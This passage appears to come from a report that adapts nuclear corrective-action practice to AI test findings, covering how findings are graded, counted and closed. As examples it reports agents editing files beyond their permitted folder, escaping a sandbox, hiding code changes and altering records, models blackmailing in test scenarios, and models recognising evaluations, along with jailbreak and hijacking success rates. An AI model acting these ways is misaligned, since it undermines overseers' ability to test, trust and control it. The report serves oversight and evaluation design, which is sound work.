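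Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires nearly the whole corrective action sequence. A company that finds a nonconformity has to deal with it, look for its cause and for similar problems, take any action needed, review whether the action worked, and keep records. Most of this is also in ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices. But the clause applies only if the company breaches a requirement, so a company that never wrote a rule about sandboxes would have no nonconformity when an agent escaped from one. The clause also doesn't require anyone independent to approve closure.

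Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on September 29 in which they agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The government can't enforce the accord, but an external auditor could be useful if the companies let it sample closed findings and see the original logs, as METR did at OpenAI.

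### METR's proposal for investigating incidents

The published proposal closest to a corrective action program came from METR on July 28, a week after OpenAI's announcement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants developers to log incidents in which AI agents act against people's intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations, or at least review them closely. They would ask which models took part, what safeguards were running, whether the behavior came from particular training runs, and whether the planned countermeasures would reliably address the cause.

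METR had some basis for thinking the problem was general. In May it had published 44 incidents from several developers in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. By reading such cases together, METR was doing a form of trending from outside the companies.

The proposal covers recording, grading and finding the cause, and it adds an independent opinion on the fix. It covers ordinary findings less fully. They would stay in the log without an investigation, although the notes of May and the alert of June looked fairly ordinary when they arrived. The proposal would also require more access than METR has had, because investigators would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI gave it six days on site and left the planned fixes out of scope, so the last of METR's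 own questions went unanswered.

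## Recording, grading and trending AI test findings

An engineer who finds a leaking pump at a nuclear plant can look up how much leakage is allowed, but a tester who sees an AI model do something strange often has no written standard to compare it with. At a nuclear plant, a condition adverse to quality is usually a departure from something the plant has in writing. An AI developer likewise needs written requirements before it can record, grade or count departures from them.

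### Which document is the requirement?

The obvious standard for judging AI test findings is a model spec, in which a developer describes how it wants its models to behave. According to Chan's essay for the research group GovAI, *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published one. The nuclear industry offers a precedent for holding a company to rules it wrote itself. Under the NRC's *Inspection Manual Chapter 0612* (2026), inspectors can fault a plant for failing to meet a "self-imposed standard", an expectation the plant set for itself that no law requires, but only if the plant could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure.

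One of several reasons to doubt that a model spec can do this job is that it describes a goal. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually writes its spec for where it wants its models to be within about three months, so current models break some of it from the day it comes out. Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the spec. GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. The newer model still failed on about 77 prompts, which were everyday requests rather than attempts to trick it.

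A backlog of 77 records would not be a problem for a nuclear plant. A typical US plant may receive 10,000 or more entries a year, some for problems as minor as cracks in the sidewalk, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *CAP Intelligent Advisor*. The danger is that a developer gets used to failing its own spec and stops opening records.

A developer can also eliminate a finding by changing the rule it was judged against. When training teaches a model something that conflicts with the spec, OpenAI treats it as a serious bug and adjusts either the behavior or the spec. Changing the spec is sometimes right, because some rules are bad. But nuclear inspectors look for plants that loosened an acceptance limit until a part passed, and an AI developer can do the same by editing its spec. The developer should judge each finding against the spec in force on the day of the test. If it later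 changes the rule, it should record the finding as accepted and name the person who decided.

Specs are also ambiguous. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a model to choose between two reasonable values. They asked three AI models from different companies to judge whether answers from OpenAI's models complied with OpenAI's spec. Any two judges agreed only about 70 percent of the time. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the three judges' agreement was 0.42. In some cases, two principles in the spec itself required opposite things.

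Several of the researchers worked at or with Anthropic, and they deliberately chose hard cases, so ordinary findings should be easier to judge. Even so, two careful reviewers will sometimes disagree. NRC staff may drop an issue if the requirement is ambiguous, settling it would take considerable effort, and the issue would have very low safety significance, but they may not drop it merely because the plant disagrees with them. A developer could adopt the same rule for trivial disputes about a model's tone, as long as it kept the record.

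Chan also warns that if developers have to publish how well their models follow their specs, they may write vaguer specs or leave out the behaviors they expect to have trouble with. Using the spec as the baseline for findings inside the company creates a weaker incentive to do the same.

Finally, a spec can't cover everything. OpenAI may not have thought to write a rule against agents leaving notes for one another in a software store. The NRC uses the category "issue of concern" for observations that may affect safety and deserve a closer look before anyone decides whether the plant broke a requirement. An AI developer could use the same category and give someone a deadline for deciding whether the company needs a new rule.

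Safety frameworks and system cards could also supply requirements. In safety frameworks, developers commit to particular safeguards once a model becomes capable enough. These frameworks are a good baseline for failures of those safeguards, such as a filter left switched off, but a poor guide to how a model should behave in an office task. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, contain test results and sometimes thresholds, but their coverage is patchy. Chan points out that the card for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex discusses sandboxes and destructive actions but includes no clear test of whether the model pauses for approval when it should.

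The best baseline for a single test is usually a sentence someone wrote before running it. Guo and Wolfe gave each of their prompts a short rubric defining compliance, and checked the rubrics against human judgments of sample answers. The invented office agent was told not to change any file outside its folder, and nobody needs to interpret a constitution to see that it did so six times. The spec is then most useful for deciding whether the instruction was reasonable and how much a breach matters.

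### A record for the six runs

The tester's original record contained the model version, the instruction, the count and the logs. A fuller one might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, settings and system instructions |
| Test conditions | Office tasks on a test computer, with nobody supervising; the agent could write to the whole drive |
| Requirement | Task instruction to change no file outside the folder; date and clause of the model spec |
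| Runs and failures | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| What happened | In five runs the agent saved a spare copy of its work elsewhere; in one it overwrote a shared price list |
| Severity if this happened in use | Staff could send customers wrong prices; no backup existed |
| How easily it happens again | Needs no special prompt; not yet tried with other tasks |
| How testers found it | Planned test |
| Safeguard that should have stopped it | File permissions, which were open |
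| Cause | Unknown |
| Similar records | Two from the previous model |
| May people use this version meanwhile? | Only with write access limited to the folder; decision by a named manager |

"6 of 200" is a better entry than "3 percent" because readers can work out from it how uncertain the figure is. Six failures in 200 runs are consistent with a true rate of about 1 to 6 percent, so a result of 2 percent from another team wouldn't conflict with this one.

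The cause has its own line so that testers don't mix it with what they saw, the way the Davis-Besse reviewer did when blaming the flanges. The NRC's optional worksheet for inspectors has separate sections for the requirement the plant failed to meet and for a factual description of the condition.

The line about how the problem was found also comes from the NRC, which separates violations that plant staff found by looking, violations that its own inspectors found, and violations that became obvious when something broke. An AI developer could similarly separate problems its own testers found, problems outsiders found, and problems that came to light because a model caused damage.

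*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for outsiders to report flaws in AI systems. It includes much of the same information, such as the system version, the policy at issue, and how severe and common the flaw is. The form is meant to help a developer reproduce a flaw and decide how urgent it is. A company's internal record has to remain useful for longer, so it also needs to include which safeguard failed, links to similar findings and the decision about what users may do in the meantime.

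Bug bounties, which pay people for reporting problems, have narrower rules. In March OpenAI (2026) opened one for safety problems. It accepts attacks in which hidden text hijacks someone's AI agent only if they work at least 50 percent of the time. It excludes general jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get a model to break its rules. It offers up to $7,500 for serious, consistently reproducible problems, according to SecurityWeek. A separate contest, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got one model, in one product, to answer five dangerous biology questions.

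These rules make sense for deciding what to pay for, since a company can't check every report of a model behaving oddly once, but they would be bad rules for deciding what to record. If the office agent did a million tasks a month and broke its instruction in 3 percent of them, it would break it 30,000 times a month. One run in 200 overwrote a shared file, which implies about 5,000 overwritten files a month, but that estimate is based on a single overwrite, so the true number could be anywhere from about 130 to 27,500.

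### How bad is it?

Researchers have proposed several ways to grade findings about AI agents, and they disagree about what a grade should measure.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes grading an agent's response to an attack from L0 to L6 by the worst thing the agent actually did. An agent that ignores the attack gets L0, and one that sends private content to an outside address and then deletes the evidence gets L6. The grade rises when an agent uses privileges it shouldn't have, goes outside its assigned area or does something it can't undo. Using this scale, the researchers found that an agent had leaked information across a boundary under a defense with a recorded attack success rate of zero. They compute the grade from the log by fixed rules. A panel of AI judges mostly reproduced the grades but tended to miss chains of actions in which each step was worse than the one before.

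*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) instead grades a finding by its category and a score for how completely the attack worked. A score of 0.9 or more makes a finding Critical in some categories, including tool misuse and leaked passwords, and High in others, including bias. Lower scores give lower grades. This method is quick, and a human operator can change the grade, leaving a record for auditors. But the office agent's harmless spare copy and its overwritten price list could well get the same grade, since both are clear cases of tool misuse.

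In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), experts score each flaw from 1 to 10 on severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility. Separate scores are useful, but adding them up would understate repeat problems. A flaw that returns after a fix is no longer novel, so its total would be lower than it was the first time. Nuclear plants treat a repeat as a reason to take the problem more seriously.

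A developer should probably grade each finding by the worst action, as *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* does, and record the failure rate in a separate column. As at a nuclear plant, the grade should also reflect what the same action could have done with real files. The spare copies were harmless in the test, but a spare copy of the payroll in a folder that everyone can open would expose employees' pay.

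An AI developer could automate some of the grading with fixed triggers like those at NIST's research reactor, raising a finding's grade whenever an agent does something irreversible, touches a system outside the test, tampers with its logs, or repeats a behavior that testers recorded in an earlier model. A trigger such as "shows intent to deceive" would work much less well, because people would argue every time about whether it applied.

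### What counts as a repeat?

A nuclear plant may keep the same pump for thirty years, while an AI developer may replace its main model three times in one year. If the new model shows the same problem as the old one, the developer has to decide whether to treat it as a recurrence or a new problem.

The NRC dealt with a similar question under its maintenance rule, which requires plants to monitor whether their maintenance works. Its *Maintenance Rule Frequently Asked Questions*, last updated in 2000, describes a repetitive failure as "Same Failure - Same Cause". If the same failure occurs on different equipment, for example because of technicians' errors, the plant should look for a common cause.

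Suppose investigators discover that the office agent's training had rewarded it for finishing tasks by any means. File permissions should have stopped the agent, but the developer had given it access to the whole drive. Testers then record six more findings in the next two models.

| Later finding | Same behavior | Same cause | Same failed safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 edits a file outside its folder to finish faster | Yes | Yes | Yes |
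| Model 2 edits a file outside its folder after losing track of the instruction in a long session | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model 2 sends a forbidden email to finish faster | No | Yes | No |
| Model 3 deletes a calendar entry, against instructions, to finish faster | No | Yes | No |
| Model 3 opens personnel files outside its folder after a vague request | No | No | Yes |
| Text on a web page hijacks model 3, which sends files from outside its folder to a stranger | No | No | Yes |
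| **Repeats** | **2** | **3** | **4** |

The developer can honestly report two, three or four repeats, depending on what counts as a match. Under the NRC staff's wording, which requires both the failure and the cause to match, it would report one. If any kind of match is enough, all six are repeats.

The NRC's definition of a repeat is too strict for AI, mainly because developers often don't know what caused a failure, whereas mechanics can take a failed pump apart to look for the cause. A developer that counts a repeat only after establishing the same cause twice will count almost none, and the less it investigates, the better its record will look.

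Matching by behavior is easier, since a tester can do it on the day of the test, but the number of repeats depends on how broadly the developer describes the behavior. The count is two for "edits files outside its folder" and at least four for "acts beyond its instructions". The same ambiguity made it hard to say whether OpenAI's September incident was a repeat of July's. The developer should settle its list of behaviors before testing starts, or someone will choose a description that keeps the count low enough to meet the release date.

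Matching findings by the safeguard that failed is the most neglected of these methods, and it may be the most useful because safeguards stay in use longer than models. Ordinary file permissions would have prevented four of the findings in the table, and an engineer could fix those permissions in an afternoon without knowing how the models reason.

So a record should have a line for each kind of match. A match on behavior or safeguard should raise the grade automatically, since testers can observe both. If there was an earlier corrective action, a match on cause should prompt investigators to ask why it failed. For attacks by outsiders, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes a way to classify jailbreaks by how they work, using fixed rules. That would help different testers give the same attack the same label, though how an attack works is not quite the same as why the model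 was vulnerable to it.

The developer also has to decide how far back to look. NRC staff generally advised plants to review two operating and refueling cycles or three years, whichever is shorter, but to look further back for equipment they rarely test. A developer might use the last three models or the last two years, whichever covers more, because a calendar limit alone could leave out tests it runs only once per major release.

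Successive models are more like batches of tablets from the same factory than like pumps, because they share much of their training data, reward methods and staff. After a bad batch, drug makers don't assume the next one is free of the same problem.

### Thirty-six findings per 1,000 hours

Once a developer has comparable records, it can check whether it is finding problems more often than before. Like the pump maker counting complaints, it needs a rate rather than a raw count, and it should compare that rate with a limit that depends on how much it tested.

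Suppose that in the past a developer found 20 problems per 1,000 hours of testing. Call this baseline rate u, and let n be the amount of new testing in thousands of hours. The usual upper limit is

u + 3√(u/n).

The square root measures how much the rate normally varies by chance, and the 3 sets the limit at three times that amount above the baseline. If nothing has changed, the rate should exceed the limit by chance only three or four times in a thousand.

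| | Short campaign | Long campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Test hours | 500 | 2,000 |
| Findings expected at the baseline rate | 10 | 40 |
| Findings recorded | 18 | 72 |
| Rate per 1,000 hours | 36 | 36 |
| Limit per 1,000 hours | about 39 | about 29 |
| Result | Within the limit | Above the limit |

The rate is the same in both columns, but luck is a plausible explanation only in the short campaign, where it can nearly double the count. Over 2,000 hours luck mostly averages out, and at the baseline rate only a few campaigns in a million would produce 72 or more findings.

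The long campaign is also equal to four short ones combined. A developer that tests each new model for 500 hours, finds 18 problems each time and restarts the count with every release will pass four times in a row, even though its models now produce problems at nearly twice the earlier rate. Even a single pass can be a reason for concern. If the rate had not changed, 18 or more findings in 500 hours would occur only about 1.4 percent of the time, so a sensible manager would be uneasy after the first campaign.

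Adding campaigns together can also hide a recent increase in problems. If a developer finds 30 problems in its first 1,500 hours, exactly the baseline rate, and then 27 in the last 500, its total of 57 is within the limit for 2,000 hours, but the last campaign is far above its own limit of 19. When nuclear plants wanted to average the failures of rarely tested equipment over three or four years instead of two, the NRC allowed longer periods but warned that they could mask performance problems. An AI developer should look at both the latest campaign and the running total.

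### What the arithmetic assumes

The formula assumes that findings are independent, but they often aren't. One open file permission can produce a dozen findings in an afternoon. If every underlying fault produced three records, the limit for 2,000 hours would rise to nearly 73 findings, and the 72 that looked alarming would be within it. Part of the remedy is to file one record per problem and note the number of failing runs in it, so that the office agent's six runs make one record. This works only if all testers follow the same rule, because a team that files six records for six runs will appear to have found six times as many problems.

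The baseline is an estimate. If it comes from only 1,000 hours of earlier testing, it is based on 20 findings, and the true rate could easily have been 25 per 1,000 hours. The limit for 2,000 hours would then be about 35.6 per 1,000, which the new rate of 36 barely exceeds.

The hours also have to be comparable, and this is probably the weakest assumption in 2026. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* is subtitled "From Weeks to Hours", and if automated tools can compress the work that much, an hour of testing now covers more than it did last year. If a developer buys a tool that finds twice as many flaws per hour, an unchanged model will go from 20 to 40 findings per 1,000 hours, and a model with half as many flaws will seem not to have improved.

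The developer can check this by running the new tool on the old model. If it finds 40 problems per 1,000 hours there, that rate is the new baseline. This requires keeping old models available for testing, which costs money but is useful for other reasons too. Human testers also change over several weeks, as they get bored and get better at breaking a model.

The spec changes too. Guo and Wolfe judged all the models by a recent spec, which the older models' training had not covered, and they acknowledge that this partly explains why OpenAI's newer models score higher. They also found that GPT-5 Thinking complied 89 percent of the time and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. Chance could easily produce this difference of about 12 prompts out of 596, so it would be wrong to report it as a decline.

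A falling rate of findings isn't necessarily good news either. Chan warns that as models get better at understanding their situation, testers may find it harder to draw out the behavior they are looking for. Testing would then produce fewer findings, even though the model would show the behavior just as often outside the laboratory.

The formula is still useful for deciding when to look harder, and it takes little effort to apply. It would have shown a developer with 18 findings in each of four campaigns that the four sets should not be treated as separate matters. It is much less suitable for proving to a regulator that a model is safe.

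### What happens when managers reward low counts

The easiest way to reduce the number of findings is to record fewer of them. A manager whose bonus depends on that number can discourage recording without ordering anyone to hide anything. If he asks whether a finding is really worth recording, testers will soon learn that he wants them to say no.

The NRC dealt with this problem in the 1990s. Under the maintenance rule, a plant puts poorly performing equipment into a category that requires closer monitoring. Someone who had heard that the agency was judging plants by how many systems were in that category pointed out that this would discourage plants from putting systems there. The NRC replied that it did not use the number as a performance indicator. When a plant suggested counting the systems that returned to the category within two years of leaving it, the agency called this an appropriate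 starting point, if the plant also looked at why they had returned.

An AI developer could count the closed findings that come back in either of its next two models. A team can't directly lower this count by recording fewer problems, but it can by not retesting, so the developer should also report how many closed findings it retested. If 3 of 60 retested findings came back, that is informative, but 0 of 2 means very little.

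The share of serious findings reported by outsiders or users, or revealed by actual damage, is harder to manipulate because the company doesn't control who else is looking. A plant that learns of most of its problems from NRC inspectors has a weak program even if its own count is low. The same would be true of an AI developer that learned of most of its serious problems from bounty hunters and newspapers.

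Bounties, by contrast, can inflate the number of findings, because a researcher paid per report has a reason to split one flaw into five. A developer should therefore not add bounty reports to its own testers' findings when it calculates a rate.

### Letting software sort the records

If a developer encourages people to report everything, someone has to read all the reports. Nuclear plants have the same burden, and Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* puts its cost at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry*, a guide sponsored by EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, advises utilities on reducing it.

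The best-known tool for this is *MIRACLE*, software from Idaho National Laboratory that is trained on a plant's old condition reports and gives each new report a confidence score for whether it describes a condition adverse to quality. The laboratory, which developed the software, estimates that it will save a plant the equivalent of several full-time staff. According to Reuters Events, it can also look for patterns in unlabeled records. That could matter more than the savings, because in principle such software could detect that reports about clogged filters, dirty air coolers and rust on the reactor head tend to arrive together.

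However, software trained on old grading decisions will also learn the mistakes in them. Software trained on Davis-Besse's records might well have graded the next report of acid on the reactor head "Routine" with high confidence, and the staff would have taken that grade as independent support for their own judgment.

AI developers are likely to go further and have one model read another's findings, and they will probably run into the same trouble. The AI judges in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* all tended to miss the same thing, so adding more of them would not have helped much. *SpecEval* (Ahmed et al., 2026) checked 16 models from six developers against the developers' published statements, using each developer's own model as the judge, and still found gaps of up to 20 percent. A judge from the same family as the model it grades may share its blind spots, so the real gaps could be larger.

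Such software is safest when it suggests links between records and orders the queue, while people decide what to drop. People should also regularly reread a random sample of the records it ranked lowest. Even a 1 percent error rate across 10,000 records would leave 100 misgraded, and the serious ones would be at the bottom of the queue.

### Sharing findings between companies

Nuclear plants can learn of problems from others, as the NRC's notice about biodiesel shows. Ma, Bao and colleagues (2022) reviewed the industry's data for the NRC and describe plant-specific, national and international sources. These sources help a plant only if its staff use them, as Davis-Besse showed.

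AI developers have at least as much to gain, because their models fail in similar ways. OpenAI's announcement in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Zhang and colleagues tested twelve models from four companies and found clear cases of bad behavior in all of them.

One obstacle is that flaws in a model's behavior have no shared names. Ordinary software flaws get a public CVE number, so a bank and a hospital can tell whether they are dealing with the same one. OpenAI's policy for issuing these numbers excludes jailbreaks and other behavioral flaws, which it directs people to report through other channels. A CVE normally refers to a defect in particular versions of a program that a patch can remove, so the exclusion is understandable, but it means the same jailbreak can have a different name at each company. Longpre and colleagues want better ways of getting flaw reports to everyone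 whose systems might be affected, which would be difficult without shared names.

Each developer's own rules determine what counts as a finding, so a shared list of "violations" would mostly show how the companies' policies differ. Developers would do better to share descriptions of what happened and let each company decide whether it was a finding.

Some details of AI test findings are dangerous to share because others could use them to cause harm. An attacker could copy a working jailbreak, whereas a notice about bad diesel fuel doesn't help anyone attack a power plant. AI companies also compete for customers more directly than most power plants do, so they have reason to worry about how rivals would use their lists of failures. Chan still wants developers to publish collections of significant spec violations, linked to the relevant part of the spec, but accepts that they may have to leave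 out sensitive details.

The developer could share a shorter version of the office agent's record. Other developers would need to know that an agent edited files outside its folder in 6 of 200 ordinary office tasks, that in the worst case it destroyed a shared file, and that open permissions allowed this. They wouldn't need the model's name, its training data or the exact instructions. A jailbreak report could give the type of attack without the text. That would be enough for another company to run its own 200 tasks the same afternoon.

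Someone would have to collect these notices and remove the company names. The NRC can do this for reactors because it licenses them all, and plants trust INPO partly because it belongs to the industry. An AI exchange could be run by a government body, which could require reports that companies' lawyers would review word by word, or by an industry body, which might get franker reports but only from its members. Companies now disclose little about ordinary findings, so starting with an industry body and moving serious cases to a regulator later seems more realistic than waiting for a law.

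## Deciding when an AI test finding is closed

The training team retrains the invented office agent and gives it the original task 200 more times. This time it never changes a file outside its folder, and the team asks to close the finding so that the release can go ahead. The result is encouraging, but an agent that still failed in 1.5 percent of its runs would have about a one in twenty chance of passing all 200. At a million tasks a month, that failure rate would mean 15,000 forbidden file changes. The result would be even weaker evidence if the team had trained the agent on the same task it used for the retest.

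A developer can avoid many arguments about closure by writing down, before anyone attempts a fix, what the retest will consist of and who outside the training team will judge the result.

### How many clean runs are enough?

If an agent fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that the clean runs leave reasonably open, known as the 95 percent upper bound:

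p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 runs, this is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder to surgeons, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a death can claim only that the risk of death is probably below 10 percent.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that an unchanged agent (3%) passes | Chance that a much better agent (0.1%) passes |
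|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 22% | 95% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5% | 90% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 0.2% | 82% |
| 998 | 0.3% | Almost none | 37% |

Two hundred clean runs are good evidence that the fix lowered the failure rate, but not that it lowered it enough. To claim a tenfold improvement, from 3 percent to below 0.3 percent, the team needs 998 clean runs. With a rule that strict, though, even an agent whose failure rate had fallen thirtyfold, to 0.1 percent, would fail the retest nearly two times in three.

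The developer can relax the rule to allow one failure, as long as it says so beforehand. At most one failure in 1,580 runs supports the same 0.3 percent claim, and the much better agent passes 53 percent of the time. But if the team plans on 998 runs, sees one failure and only then extends the test to 1,580, the chance of passing an agent that fails exactly 0.3 percent of the time rises from 5 percent to nearly 8 percent.

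The formula also ignores what the developer knew before the retest. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that it is better to be candid than conservative and to use all available information. Suppose the records show that half of a team's past fixes did nothing and the other half cut the failure rate to 0.1 percent. After 50 clean runs, there is still a 19 percent chance that the latest fix did nothing. If only one in ten of the team's past fixes did nothing, the chance is about 2.5 percent. A developer that tracks which closed findings come back can therefore work out how much retesting each team's fixes need. It should take the success rates of past fixes from its own register, since most teams judge their own fixes favorably.

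Some failures are so harmful that no practical number of retests could show they are rare enough. Testers would need about 300,000 clean runs to show that the agent destroys a shared file less than once in 100,000 tasks. The developer would do better to lock the file permissions and have an engineer try to write outside the folder in every way they can think of. A few dozen attempts might be enough, because permissions work the same way every time.

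### Retesting until the agent passes

If a failure occurs in 3 percent of runs and the fix did nothing, a 50-run retest has a 22 percent chance of showing no failures. A team that runs three such retests and reports only the best has a 52 percent chance of a clean result, compared with 1 percent if it must report all 150 runs together. A judge considered this practice, known as "testing into compliance," in the case over Barr Laboratories' drug releases. The drug rule applies to AI tests almost unchanged. The developer should set the number of retests beforehand and count every result.

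AI developers can also do this by accident. A team may try one fix after another until a retest passes. Because each retest is of a new version, nobody seems to be repeating a test. But if ten useless fixes each get a 50-run retest, the chance that at least one passes is more than 90 percent. BioPharm International attributes some of the drug industry's abuse of retesting to poor training in mathematics.

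Separating exploration from confirmation solves most of this. Once a drug company has rejected a batch, the FDA sets no limit on further tests to find the cause, because the company has nothing left to gain from a pass. A training team could likewise run the agent as often as it wanted while the finding stayed open, then get a fixed number of attempts at a confirmation test. If the team gets three attempts, each should require 1,363 clean runs instead of the 998 required for a single attempt. This keeps the overall chance of passing an agent that fails 0.3 percent of the time below 5 percent. The closure record should list the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

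### Training on the test

The clearest evidence that a clean retest can mislead comes from Anthropic, which had found that Claude Opus 4 and other models sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer in fictional scenarios that tempted them to. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried the obvious remedy of training Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the test.

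Training on about 10,000 examples of the model resisting temptation cut its failure rate only from 22 percent to 15 percent. Examples in which it also explained its values cut the rate to about 3 percent, and about three times as much of this data cut it to about 1 percent. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, so retesting with only the original scenarios would have made the fix look more successful than it was. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas, worked as well on the original test and better on an older version of the audit.

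Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much in general, though they consider it sensible for narrow problems, such as one particular jailbreak. Their warning also applies to a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached a blackmail rate near zero after this kind of training but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. In later work on Anthropic's alignment blog, researchers found agents altering records and hiding a code change in other simulated settings.

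Fixes can be broader than this. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems design training methods for ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the systems had not trained against, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, according to Anthropic, the AI systems closed 85 percent of the gap in safety scores, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. If AI systems start producing fixes this quickly, there won't be enough good tests to confirm that the fixes work.

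Closing a finding therefore requires holding some tests back. Before anyone attempts a fix, a reviewer from outside the training team should write variants of the failing task and keep them secret. For the office agent, the reviewer might use other programs, longer sessions, and an instruction buried in the middle of a document. Part of this is easy to automate. Anthropic's repair tool A3, for example, splits the examples it generates into sets for training, for tuning, and for a final test on unfamiliar cases. But once the training team learns which secret variants failed, those variants become training material and the reviewer has to write new ones.

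The developer can also grade the model with an AI judge that wasn't used in training, to guard against a model that has learned one judge's quirks. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that were trained on one AI judge's scores and then graded by a different one.

### A thousand runs of ten tasks

The variety of tasks matters as much as the number of runs. Suppose the agent always breaks the rule on one kind of office task in twenty and never on the others, so its overall failure rate is 5 percent. A tester picks ten kinds of task at random and runs each one 100 times. There is a 60 percent chance that the bad kind is not among the ten. In that case all 1,000 runs will be clean, and the formula will give a bound of 0.3 percent, even though the tester made only ten independent tries. If he had picked a kind of task at random for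 each of 200 runs, he would almost certainly have hit the bad one.

Running each task only a few times is also inadequate if the failure occurs by chance. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes a test that ran each prompt only three times on each model. Models scored between about 0.77 and 0.99 out of 1, and for several, a large majority of prompts produced no failures. But a prompt that causes a failure 3 percent of the time has a 91 percent chance of producing none in three tries.

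A reasonable plan for the office agent would be to do 1,000 confirmation runs on 200 secret variants, five runs each. If all the failures come from two or three variants, that is a clue to the cause.

### New attacks on an old fix

The formula treats each run as a random draw, but an attacker chooses what to try. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI, describes an evaluation of an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model resisted known hijacking attacks well, and the strongest worked 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then developed attacks for this model on one set of tasks and tried them on another, where the best worked 81 percent of the time.

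Attackers also succeed more often when they can retry. CAISI tried five malicious tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57 percent with one attempt to 80 percent with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed, so some tasks must have been much harder than others.

A finding of this kind would never close if the developer had to show that nobody could break the model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in every system it has tested, though experts now need longer to find them for some models.

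The better rule is to have people who did not build the fix try to defeat it within a preset time budget, and to record how long they tried. "Two experts failed to defeat it in 40 hours" is a modest claim, but later testers can compare their results with it. If an attack that used to take six hours now takes sixty, the developer should report the problem as reduced.

The record also needs to specify whether the developer is closing a finding about one attack or about the weakness behind it. According to a blog post by Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI reported that before releasing GPT-5.6 it had mitigated the jailbreaks UK AISI had found, and that the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. If so, OpenAI could fairly have closed its findings on those attacks, but it should have kept a finding open on the underlying weakness.

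The office agent broke its rule with no attacker involved, so a shorter test would be enough. A tester could spend a day writing tasks in which the rule gets in the way, such as when the folder is full or the file the agent needs is in a neighboring folder.

Testers also have to attack the version that customers will use. The Decoder reported that UK AISI took six hours to find a jailbreak that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that a configuration issue kept the institute from verifying that the final version worked. Reviewers need to be able to record "could not verify", and that result should leave a finding open.

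### Does the agent know it is a test?

A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test can pass any number of retests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews evidence that this can happen. When asked, leading models can tell records of tests from records of real use well above chance. Inserting or removing reasoning about being tested also changed how often models acted covertly.

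Researchers can also adjust a model's internal activity to make it less likely to mention that it is being tested. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely in some cases to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026).

It is uncertain how much a model's behavior changes when it suspects a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. But a model can suspect a test without saying so, so counting such statements gives only a lower bound on how often models suspect one. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to have recognized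 the evaluation.

Nobody can yet correct a failure rate for a model's awareness that it is being tested, so developers have to work around it. They can search the retest logs for the model's remarks about testing and report the number of clean runs with and without the runs that contain such remarks. They can build part of the retest from real work sessions that customers have agreed to share. If they have access to the model's internals, they can rerun the test while suppressing this awareness and compare the results.

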